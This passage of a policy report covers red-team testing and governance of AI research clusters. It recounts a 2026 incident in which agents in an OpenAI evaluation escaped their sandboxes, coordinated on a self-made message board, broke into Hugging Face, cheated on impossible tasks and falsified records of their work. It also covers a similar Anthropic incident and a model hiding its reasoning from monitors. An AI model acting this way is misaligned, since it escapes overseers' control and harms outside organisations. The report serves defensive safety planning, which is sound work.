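Attackers also learn from their mistakes. In the special uranium tests of FT-34, one team of inspectors caught three manipulations because the same piece of altered equipment had malfunctioned. The organisers corrected the fault, and later manipulations of that kind succeeded. Another detection followed a technician's careless remark, and the organisers then briefed the laboratory staff more thoroughly. The last team, three professional scientists, detected none of the 12 manipulations it faced. The overall detection rate of 4 per cent combines early attempts by beginners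 with later ones by practised cheaters, and only the later ones resemble what a determined state would do. But if those 12 had been independent trials, they would have been compatible with a detection rate of up to 22 per cent.

The attempts are also not a random sample of the attacks a rival might use. A prover would look for the single best method, perhaps one the red team never thought of, and use it only when ready. Many software flaws work either every time or not at all, so a success rate of 10 per cent may mean that one attack in ten is completely reliable. The formula is best used to reject exaggerated claims about a small test, but it can't certify that a mechanism is secure.

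For this reason, variety is more valuable than repetition. Ten teams with different backgrounds, each trying three ideas, will probably discover more than one team trying 30 variations. The test report should group the attempts by method and give the number of distinct methods tried. It should also list the parts of the system that nobody attacked, since readers might otherwise assume those parts had withstood attack.

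After engineers repair a weakness that an attack exposed, the original team should repeat the attack to confirm that it no longer works, and try close variations in case the repair blocks only the exact version the engineers saw. A new team should then attack the whole system, because a change in one mechanism can weaken another. After a major change, earlier failed attacks no longer count in full towards the total. If the team failed 30 times before an update to the chips' firmware and 30 times after it, the parties can count all 60 failures only for attacks that the update could not have affected.

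## How red teams test the facility's security

A research cluster has to withstand attacks by foreign intelligence services, insiders, and the AI agents that run on its own machines. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In a security test, the operator defends the cluster, unlike in a test of the verification, and the red team starts with only the access that the attacker it is imitating would have.

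### Three attackers

The table suggests tasks for each red team and results that the defenders should treat as failures.

| Attacker | Where the red team starts | What it attempts | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | Outside, with a large budget and some knowledge of the site | Steal a decoy model, read research notes, alter an experiment's results | The decoy leaves the building, the team opens the notes or changes a result, or it keeps its access past an agreed deadline |
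| Insider | With one person's badge, account and knowledge | Copy the decoy, run an unapproved job, change a log | One person completes an action that should need two |
| AI agents | Inside one approved job | Reach the internet, contact another job, obtain more chips, keep running after the job ends | Any crossing of the job's boundary, even a harmless one |

The decoy is a worthless file with the same size and protection as a real model, so the team can steal it without putting secrets at risk. The deadline for finding an intruder depends on the egress limit. At one megabit a second, sending out a one-terabyte model takes 93 days, so defenders who wanted a tenfold margin would have to find the intruder within nine days. That deadline would not protect research secrets, because an intruder could send out a ten-kilobyte description of an algorithm in less than a tenth of a second. This is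 why opening the notes already counts as a failure.

British financial regulators have found it valuable to simulate insiders with high privileges. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, these exercises test the controls inside a network, where defences may be weaker than at the edge. A verifiable cluster also admits a rival's inspectors, so the red team should act as inspectors as well as technicians and researchers.

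AI agents are different because the operator puts them inside the cluster on purpose and in large numbers. They may also attack without anyone telling them to. A red team therefore needs two tests. In one, it instructs a capable model to break out of its job. In the other, it gives the model an ordinary task that happens to be impossible and watches what the model tries. The second situation led to a real attack at OpenAI in July 2026.

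### How regulators test banks

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have tested British financial firms with a scheme called CBEST since 2014. The testers imitate attackers who might target that firm, and they attack the live systems it uses to serve its customers. The regulator oversees the test, but the firm hires two independent, accredited companies, one to study the likely attackers and one to carry out the attack. A small control group of senior staff manages the test, and nobody else at the firm is supposed to know about it.

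The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* divides a test into four phases. In the first, which takes about six weeks, the regulator names the services whose failure would do the most harm and the firm lists the systems behind them. They then agree on what the testers should try to do to each system: read its data, alter it or interrupt the service. On a research cluster, the list would include the store of model weights, the experiment records and the gateway. The verifier would need a say in these decisions because it owns some of the equipment at the gateway.

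The second phase takes about ten weeks. The intelligence company finds out what an attacker could learn about the firm, including from leaked information, and writes scenarios based on documented attacks. If it finds a serious weakness, it must tell the control group at once. The firm can fix the weakness immediately, and the testers may later act as if it were still there, so that reporting it doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

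The attack itself takes about 14 weeks. The testers try to capture "flags", which are targets that match the goals of a real attacker. If progress is slow, the firm can give them a "leg up" past an obstacle, with the regulator's agreement. Allowing this would make sense for a cluster too, because a team that spent all 14 weeks failing to get through the outer defences would learn nothing about the security of the stored weights.

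In the last phase, the firm writes a repair plan. The regulator then monitors the repairs for six to 12 months, or longer if necessary. It can also order a CBEST after an incident to help confirm that repairs have worked. The rule for a cluster should be stricter, requiring testers to repeat every successful attack before secret work resumes.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar scheme, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which also provides for tests on live systems. The 2025 version made "purple-teaming", in which attackers and defenders work through the attack together, mandatory, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*. Large EU banks must take such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). Three years between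 tests would be too long for a research cluster, whose models and software may change several times in one year.

A TIBER-EU test ends with a summary report and an attestation, which the ECB intends to help authorities recognise each other's tests. A cluster's prover would want its verifier to accept similar documents, because the full report would show how to steal the prover's models. CBEST firms have a milder version of this problem and remove technical details, such as server names, before the report reaches the regulator. Rival states would trust an edited report less than European regulators trust each other, so the prover could let the verifier's observers watch part of the test on a copy of the defences that protects only decoys.

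### What a test can certify

The Bank of England does not treat CBEST as a pass-or-fail test. As in a test of claims, the result holds only for that team, budget and level of access, and for the system as it was on those dates. It is still useful for finding weaknesses. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that the 2025 analysis of CBEST results found that firms often failed to maintain strong configuration practices, a weakness that attackers less capable than a state could exploit.

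SL5 assumes attackers with years to prepare, but CBEST testers have only a few months and must stay within the law. The Bank of England acknowledges that both limits make their attacks less realistic. The test may also exclude physical attacks. A red team also could not blackmail an engineer or alter chips at the factory, as a state might.

A test can therefore show that a cluster falls short of SL5, but not that it meets the standard. If a commercial team got the decoy out within 14 weeks, the cluster would fall short. If the team failed, assessors would still have to compare the building with the SL5 standard, examine the chips and their suppliers, review how the operator vets its staff, and ask an intelligence agency about attacks that only governments know. Even after these checks, the certificate would become outdated. After the July breach, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that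 establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because several apparently unrelated changes can combine to create a security gap.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. On 8 July 2026, agents got around both restrictions through a service that the sandboxes shared. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

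The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The agents that did most of the damage used an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

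OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had created. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found each answer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to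 learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not help them.

Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Others called it unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Training had evidently given at least some agents some restraint, but a boundary fails if even one agent crosses it and tells the others how.

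The most important missing safeguard was live monitoring. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. However, after the incident OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may overstate their effectiveness.

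The evaluations also ran without the instructions and automatic checks that OpenAI uses in its products. In later experiments, adding the product's instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. A 100-fold reduction would have cut the number of agents that joined the attack from 700 to about seven.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day, which is a strong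 reason to repeat an attack after a repair.

METR's investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents during training and the later takeover of its own cluster from the investigation, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. Its account of how the agents it investigated behaved is therefore better supported than anyone's account of how OpenAI's staff responded.

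The breach shows that agents can defeat ordinary professional security, partly by finding previously unknown weaknesses. It is much weaker evidence about a building designed for SL5, since OpenAI did not claim that level of protection for its sandboxes, nor did Hugging Face for its servers. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board speaking for himself, argued in a series of lectures that the breach followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. In his view, the main things missing were hostility to human interference and the ambition to take full control.

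*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The monitors that OpenAI had not switched on were such a method, but existing methods could not have dealt with the unknown weaknesses in its software.

METR found that the agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained a successful falsification, always on a small scale. An honest prover in a research cluster could therefore submit a false log without knowing it. This is another reason to check the prover's manifest against network taps and recomputation, which agents inside a job should not be able to access.

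### When the test itself causes the harm

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It found six runs, belonging to three incidents, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems or contributed to a break-in. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) attributes the incidents to a "configuration error" that had given the models open internet access.

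Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so an inspector who read 300 runs at random would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Sampling works well for estimating how much of a cluster's work is false, but to catch rare escapes the operator needs software that checks every run.

The tests ran on an outside partner's infrastructure, which had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic but not the outside organisations that the models attacked. Anthropic says the models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. It began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It identified the three incidents the next day and contacted its partner and the three organisations on 27 July.

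A red-team exercise on a research cluster would carry the same danger. The testers would ask a capable model to attack, and if they were wrong about where its network ended, it would attack whatever it could reach.

### Rules for a safe exercise

An exercise should begin only after people who did not build the sandbox have tried and failed to reach the outside from within it. Automatic probes should keep trying while the exercise runs. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and still missed the weaknesses that the agents found, so the facility needs a second barrier that would hold if the first failed. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work.

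A simpler option for a research cluster is to unplug the part under test. Inspectors can see that a cable is unplugged, but they may not be able to tell a configuration error from a correct setting. The testers would copy all the software they needed onto the machines beforehand, so the agents would have no shared service to exploit. Only tests of the gateway and other live connections would need a link. Those tests could use human attackers, or the link could end at a dummy network that is unplugged from everything else.

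The exercise also needs a written scope that lists the targets, permitted actions and dates, and forbids everything else. Under CBEST, contracts have to be in place before the work goes ahead, and testers need permission for the systems they attack because they could otherwise be committing a crime. Outside companies that have not agreed to take part should always be off limits. A written scope restrains people but may not restrain agents, some of which exceeded their task in July while recognizing that they were doing so, so the limits on agents have to be built into the network.

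Testers can also reduce the pressure to cheat by letting an agent report that a task is impossible and scoring a correct report as a success. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification in such cases. In the test that deliberately uses an impossible task, the team should record how often agents report that it is impossible.

Companies switch off some safeguards during capability tests because a model that refuses to attack reveals little about what it could do. This justifies removing filters that block the model's actions, but not removing monitors that only watch. Testers should avoid telling the model about the monitor, since OpenAI's Astra recorded less of its reasoning when it knew someone was reading.

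The agents in July produced around 14,000 messages and files a day, too many for people to follow, so software has to do most of the monitoring. It should use readings from network equipment as well as the agents' transcripts, because the agents may have falsified the transcripts. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its models' reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models of Astra's class, it also requires this monitoring during ordinary use with tools.

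Someone must have the authority to stop the exercise at any moment, as a CBEST control group does. At OpenAI in June, the staff on call recognised unusual activity and let the test continue. For its most severe alerts, the company now expects staff to pause the work by default unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of the monitor's finding, so an agent might keep running for an hour before being paused.

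With an egress limit of one megabit a second, 450 megabytes could leave in that hour, which is a tiny part of a one-terabyte model but more than enough for a research group's code and notes. During an exercise, a severe alert should therefore cut the outside link automatically, and people can decide afterwards whether to restore it. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it pages do not respond quickly. On a verifiable cluster, either side should be able to stop an exercise, but restarting it should require both sides' consent.

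A stop order is only useful if the operator can find everything that is running. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible. But it found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. Shutting down a cluster with an accurate manifest should be much faster, and the parties can check this by timing a rehearsal before the first attack.

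The operator also has to clean up thoroughly after each exercise. In a separate run on 19 July, agents using a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Before researchers return, the operator should change every password and key the red team could have reached, wipe the machines, and search any shared storage for leftover files. The plan should also name the person who will contact victims if an agent gets out, and set a deadline in hours for doing so, because the attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days.

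## The bodies that decide which experiments run

Inspectors at a verifiable cluster can establish what code ran, but somebody else has to decide which code researchers may run. Published proposals for who should decide range from a group of governments that would bargain over each dangerous method to a board of experts inside a single American project.

### Who would decide

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a group of governments called the Consortium decides which experiments run. It would start with the United States and China and later include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, each country would regulate its own companies, instead of the Consortium acting as a world regulator. The other countries would check what those companies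 were doing. Besides slowing research, the plan would force AI companies to be more transparent and would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Kokotajlo compares this with the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, planning together without fully trusting each other. The Consortium has no formal vote. In the scenario, governments would ban a practice everywhere once a majority of nations agree it is unsafe, with each nation's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout".

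MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much more formal. It proposes an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term. It needs consensus for any new decision, and either country can veto a decision of the Technical Body. The Council may invite other countries to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they have no vote.

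The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires no approval for those below 10<sup>22</sup>. For runs in between, the developer must submit all the training code and data beforehand, and an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. The code may use only techniques on an approved list, and the Technical Body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

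A run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations takes about 7,000 chip-hours on H100s. A 32-chip pilot would need nine days at full capacity to finish one, so most of its experiments would be too small to require the inspectors' approval. About half of the innovations in Barnett's analysis would not require it either. The draft covers such work with a separate ban on research that advances towards superintelligence, and states would check compliance mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

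IFP would leave most decisions with companies and existing American institutions. It wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let the center advise senior officials and AI companies directly. CAISI would also write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid improvement in AI. Companies would have to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and Congress would pass laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

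Under IFP's version of "pacing", if automated research crossed a set threshold, the government would offer companies incentives to move staff and chips into commercial applications or safety research. Companies could decline. IFP is wary of going further, and one of its criteria for new policies is that they should not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. A separate consortium of CAISI and industry would coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. The consortium would be a natural choice to approve the first experiments there, although IFP proposes it as a way to develop the technology.

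Kokotajlo now also favours domestic regulation as a first step, after which the United States would invite China to match it. He suggests, among other measures, a computing budget that reserves, for example, 80 per cent of a company's capacity for serving customers and leaves 20 per cent for research. Nobody would have to judge individual experiments, and inspectors could check the split by accounting for chip-hours. But the company could still use its 20 per cent for its most dangerous research.

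The fourth design, from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), assumes that the US government has taken direct control of the effort to build AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this. A board of technical experts would approve or forbid the training of new models and any expansion of what existing models may do, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding. The project would have to present a positive case for safety at each checkpoint. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

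Project leaders, including the board, would receive reports every quarter. They would also receive one whenever a model showed an ability on a set list or "effective compute" (computing adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel modelled on CRITIC, a US government system for intelligence alerts. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel that had to resolve their complaints as well as record them. A surrogate would speak for these staff to protect their anonymity.

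| | Plan A's Consortium | MIRI's Technical Body | IFP's domestic arrangement | Board of a single project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments, starting with the US and China | Technical staff under a US-China council | CAISI, other agencies and companies | Technical experts |
| Voting or veto | Bargaining, with no formal vote | Consensus on the council; a veto for each member | CAISI advises | Binding approval or refusal |
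| Information | Nearly all research, published at once | Code and data for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Company disclosures and intelligence | Regular reports and emergency warnings |
| Speed | No deadline | Emergency rules at once, for 30 days | Thresholds agreed in advance | Immediate emergency pauses |
| Appeal | Heads of government | The council | Ordinary American courts | Dissent channel for staff |
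| Power to stop a run | National regulators; destruction of data centres as a last resort | Refusal by either inspector; pause by the Technical Body | Incentives only | Refusal by the board; emergency pause |

In the MIRI draft, a training run does not start if the two inspectors disagree about it. Disagreement over an emergency rule, however, eventually lets the restricted research continue. The head of the Technical Body can immediately tighten the limits on computing or widen the definition of restricted research when waiting would be a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A country that wanted to continue newly restricted research could therefore refuse approval and wait a month. The parties could instead keep emergency rules in force until both agreed to lift them, but one appointed official could then stop a field of research indefinitely,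 which may be why the draft contains a time limit.

The board avoids deadlock between countries because only one country runs the project. A rival state would therefore have no seat on the board and would give little weight to its approval. The prover in a verifiable cluster could still use such a board for its internal decisions, but experiments would also need the verifier's consent.

### Total research transparency

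The Consortium relies on a policy called "total research transparency". Each side sees the other's research, and if either dislikes something, they negotiate over whether to ban it. The public also sees nearly all of this research.

The plan divides the information in a research data centre into two databases. One contains the model weights, records of the models' internal activity, and some datasets and settings, and nobody can look at it directly. The other contains almost everything else, including the code and the written reasoning of AI systems, and anyone can request material from it. Everything that leaves the building goes into a public archive. Outsiders can buy computing time inside and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as the companies' researchers.

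A cap of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data protects the weights. This is eight times the one-megabit-a-second limit considered earlier, and at that rate a thief could remove a one-terabyte model in under 12 days. The public archive would make an undisguised theft obvious, but the thief might hide the weights in ordinary reports.

This policy would make it much easier for a verifier to work out what an experiment was for. The prover would already have published the code, and thousands of specialists, including the prover's competitors, could read it.

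Ajeya Cotra argues for the policy in the blog Planned Obsolescence, drawing on her work at METR on a report about the risk of losing control of AI at frontier companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing an obvious connection to that risk. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form other than English, and all the participating companies said they did not use such designs. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have exposed a problem nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

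Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could remove anything before publication. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. When a wider group saw it, they raised many new considerations. Cotra argues that open research would let this discussion start on the first day. It would also make rules easier to enforce, because outsiders could see a company breaking the spirit of a rule even if the rule didn't list every exception.

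Cotra gives good evidence that current access is limited, but weaker evidence for publishing everything, since a confidential group with full access could also have asked the open questions. Plan A considers a similar arrangement, in which researchers and auditors would work inside a guarded site and release only edited reports. It estimates very roughly that 47 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak from such a site, compared with 67 per cent under total transparency. Plan A prefers transparency because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects.

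### Objections to publishing everything

Published algorithms would most obviously benefit a secret project. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario feared that researchers would discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He proposed almost the opposite policy, under which researchers would need security clearances, sharing advanced methods would be a serious crime, and Chinese officials would always be present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

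Kokotajlo replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to assess risks, but he was open to a stricter plan if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that both governments would still learn the dangerous method under the commenter's proposal, and either could then use it in secret. The commenter agreed that this would be very bad, but thought the delay made restrictions worthwhile.

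Plan A proposes slowing the discovery of new algorithms and getting most improvement from larger training runs. It would also steer researchers towards advances that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training exercises. This would reduce the leak but not stop it, and a government could not take back an algorithm it later regretted publishing.

Companies would lose some of their most valuable property. Cotra concedes that governments would have to force them to give it up, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The argument for the plan is that this loss would also remove a reason to race, because a company would gain little from developing a model whose reasoning nobody could read if competitors could copy the method immediately. That would weaken the incentive, but the first company to use a method might still profit before the others caught up.

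China might refuse for other reasons. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders could understand the risks and still prefer a less capable AI industry under their own control to a consortium that exposed sensitive research, constrained military development and weakened the Party. If so, more evidence of danger might not produce an agreement.

Officials can also dismiss evidence they have seen. The commenter who wanted secrecy doubted that more information would change many minds, because people who still dismiss the danger have already watched AI become far more powerful than they expected. Another reader of the scenario imagined an American regulator receiving emails from academics who felt that a new Indian model was subtly smarter, although standard tests did not show it. The regulator was also handling complaints that a European model was biased and that a computing centre in the ocean was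 harming fish.

The plan relies on rival companies, courts and the public to challenge a regulator who ignores a warning. They would be better informed than they are now, but nothing would oblige the regulator to agree with them, just as the June alert did not oblige OpenAI's staff to stop the ExploitGym test. Hastings-Woodhouse's design addresses this problem more directly by requiring a positive safety case, so an official could not approve a run merely because they were unconvinced of the danger. A board could still accept a poor safety case, so publishing the case and the reasons for approval would be a useful addition.

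Governments might also change the rules to suit themselves. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that any plan carried out by powerful governments has a close variant that gives them more power, which they would always have reason to choose. For example, they could keep monitoring data centres but drop the promise not to store private conversations. Kokotajlo agreed that the technology tends to concentrate power but thought that several governments, some of them democracies under public scrutiny, would be much less dangerous than a single dictator.

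### A dispute over continual learning

A dispute in the scenario shows how the Consortium would work. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI system learn new skills on the job from fairly little data. The economic value could be enormous. But regulators approve models by studying them before release, and a model that kept learning afterwards might acquire abilities that nobody had tested. Secret projects could also use the method.

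Under Plan A, researchers around the world notice the result quickly because it is public. Chinese regulators think the work is acceptable, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other. Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts the same one, and the regulators work out the details. Since each country regulates its own companies, the Chinese company could presumably continue its work until then.

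*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a decision procedure. International agreements normally narrow the room for bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes is supposed to do. Here the outcome depends on which leader has more leverage, and the last resort is to destroy each other's data centres. The critic also doubts that a proper procedure would be easy to add, because two members can deadlock and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. Kokotajlo responds that the authors debated how much structure to impose and chose to let governments decide case by case.

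Under the MIRI draft, the same proposal would fail much earlier. Continual learning would presumably not be on the list of approved techniques, so inspectors could not approve a training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations that used it. The Technical Body could add it to the list, but the United States could veto the addition. The work would stay blocked while the two sides argued, without one president having to call the other.

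The result would be the same if an American company had made the discovery and China objected. Under Plan A, the United States might use its greater bargaining power to keep the method legal, whereas the MIRI draft would give China's refusal the same weight as America's. This equality should appeal to China, but it also lets either side block harmless research to gain an advantage in another negotiation. Requiring inspectors to give written technical reasons would make such abuse easier to recognise.

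Other countries would discover the work later under the MIRI draft than under Plan A. The company might get its early results from runs below 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which it would not have to report. Those runs could still violate the ban on dangerous research, but other countries would have to learn of them from a whistleblower, an interview or a spy. Plan A would put them in the public record immediately. A research cluster could combine the two approaches by registering every experiment, however small, and requiring both sides to approve any method not yet on the list. This would be manageable in a 32-chip pilot, because most jobs would repeat already approved methods.

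### What exists now

AI companies still make most decisions about which experiments to run themselves. OpenAI, for example, announced in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay the release of a model over safety concerns. Such a committee can restrain a company's managers, but it is part of the company, and the release it can delay comes long after the experiments that produced the model.

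Outside evaluators have started to work inside AI companies. In METR's first embedded red-team exercise, a single employee worked under confidentiality so strict that for three weeks he could not even hint to his manager how it was going. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Before these pledges, Cotra wrote that embedded assessments could achieve a great deal, but that full transparency would leave the public better able to judge whether AI systems were trustworthy.

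On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor could therefore tell a company's board that its controls were failing, but could not legally compel the company to stop an experiment.

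None of these arrangements licenses individual experiments, and neither does the US-China dialogue, whose incident channel was still not operating in mid-November. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid improvements in AI and to prepare verification measures. Even if the two governments agreed on such guidelines, they would have to appoint people to apply them to each experiment in a first research cluster.

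## How proposed experiments are sorted in an early pilot

The people who approve experiments on a first cluster must judge them before anyone knows the results. They could base their decisions on how much computing an experiment uses, its subject, or what AI systems can already do. Published proposals favour different rules, and each rule handles some cases badly.

### What reviewers can find out beforehand

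Computing is the easiest thing to estimate. Training a language model takes about

6 × *N* × *D*

operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. Suppose a researcher wants to test a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, on a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens. One run takes 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or about ten hours on eight H100s. If the researcher plans 50 runs with different settings, the total is 6 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Reviewers should count the total, because otherwise a researcher could split a large project into many small ones.

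The expected gain in capability is much harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues, in MIRI's draft agreement, cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. Reviewers can use this trend to convert a claimed gain into time. An optimiser that cut training computation to a third would equal about a year of average progress, and a cut to a ninth would equal about two. Researchers can't know the result in advance, so applicants should give a range and say which result would surprise them.

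A method whose gains depend on a huge private dataset is easier to contain than one that anybody can copy by changing ten lines of code. Reviewers also have to consider whether the verifier could check the run, which at present favours repeatable jobs on a single server.

If the experiment uses AI agents, the application should list their number, their tools and the person who approves each new job they start. An agent that writes code and picks its own next experiment can do much more damage during a test than a model that only answers questions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access as the responsible approach today, and a pilot could easily adopt the same default.

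Reviewers also need to know what would happen if an experiment went wrong. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Staff can remedy most failures on a cluster by restarting a crashed job or deleting a bad model, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has spread.

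One sufficiently bad answer should send a proposal back, so the answers should not be averaged. An eight-chip experiment with no agents and repeatable code would score well on most points, even if it was likely to produce a tenfold gain that anyone could copy.

### Limits on computing

The draft agreement sets its limits in operations. The last column converts them into time on a 32-chip pilot running at full capacity.

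| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or monitoring | Up to 9 days |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Inspectors approve the code and data beforehand; approved techniques only | 9 days to 2.5 years |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | More than 2.5 years |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned | More than 90 days |

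Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. They chose 10<sup>24</sup> because it is slightly below the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, which leaves some room for better algorithms. They set a lower limit for older models because many of those models' weights are already public. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can try to prevent large modifications. The Technical Body could also make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, including for runs above 10<sup>24</sup>.

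The optimiser experiment shows the weakness of these limits. Its 50 runs total less than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so the researcher wouldn't have to report them to anyone. Suppose the new optimiser saved as much computation as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A run of 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations would then produce a model that previously took 10<sup>24</sup>. Declared projects could not use the optimiser in runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations until it was on the approved list, but a secret project could use it at once.

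Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly. If the threefold yearly trend continued, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would match today's run of 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years. The Technical Body can lower the thresholds, but it has to learn about the improvements first.

Such limits would have very little effect in a small pilot, but reviewers would still need to know how much computing each experiment uses to allocate the machines and account for the chip-hours.

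### Limits on subject

The draft's restricted-research clause applies to an experiment of any size. It covers research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and names four kinds:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute thresholds
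- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the Technical Body would classify each restricted activity as banned or controlled and could review the controlled work. Research on a specific application, such as diagnosing disease or finding new materials, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

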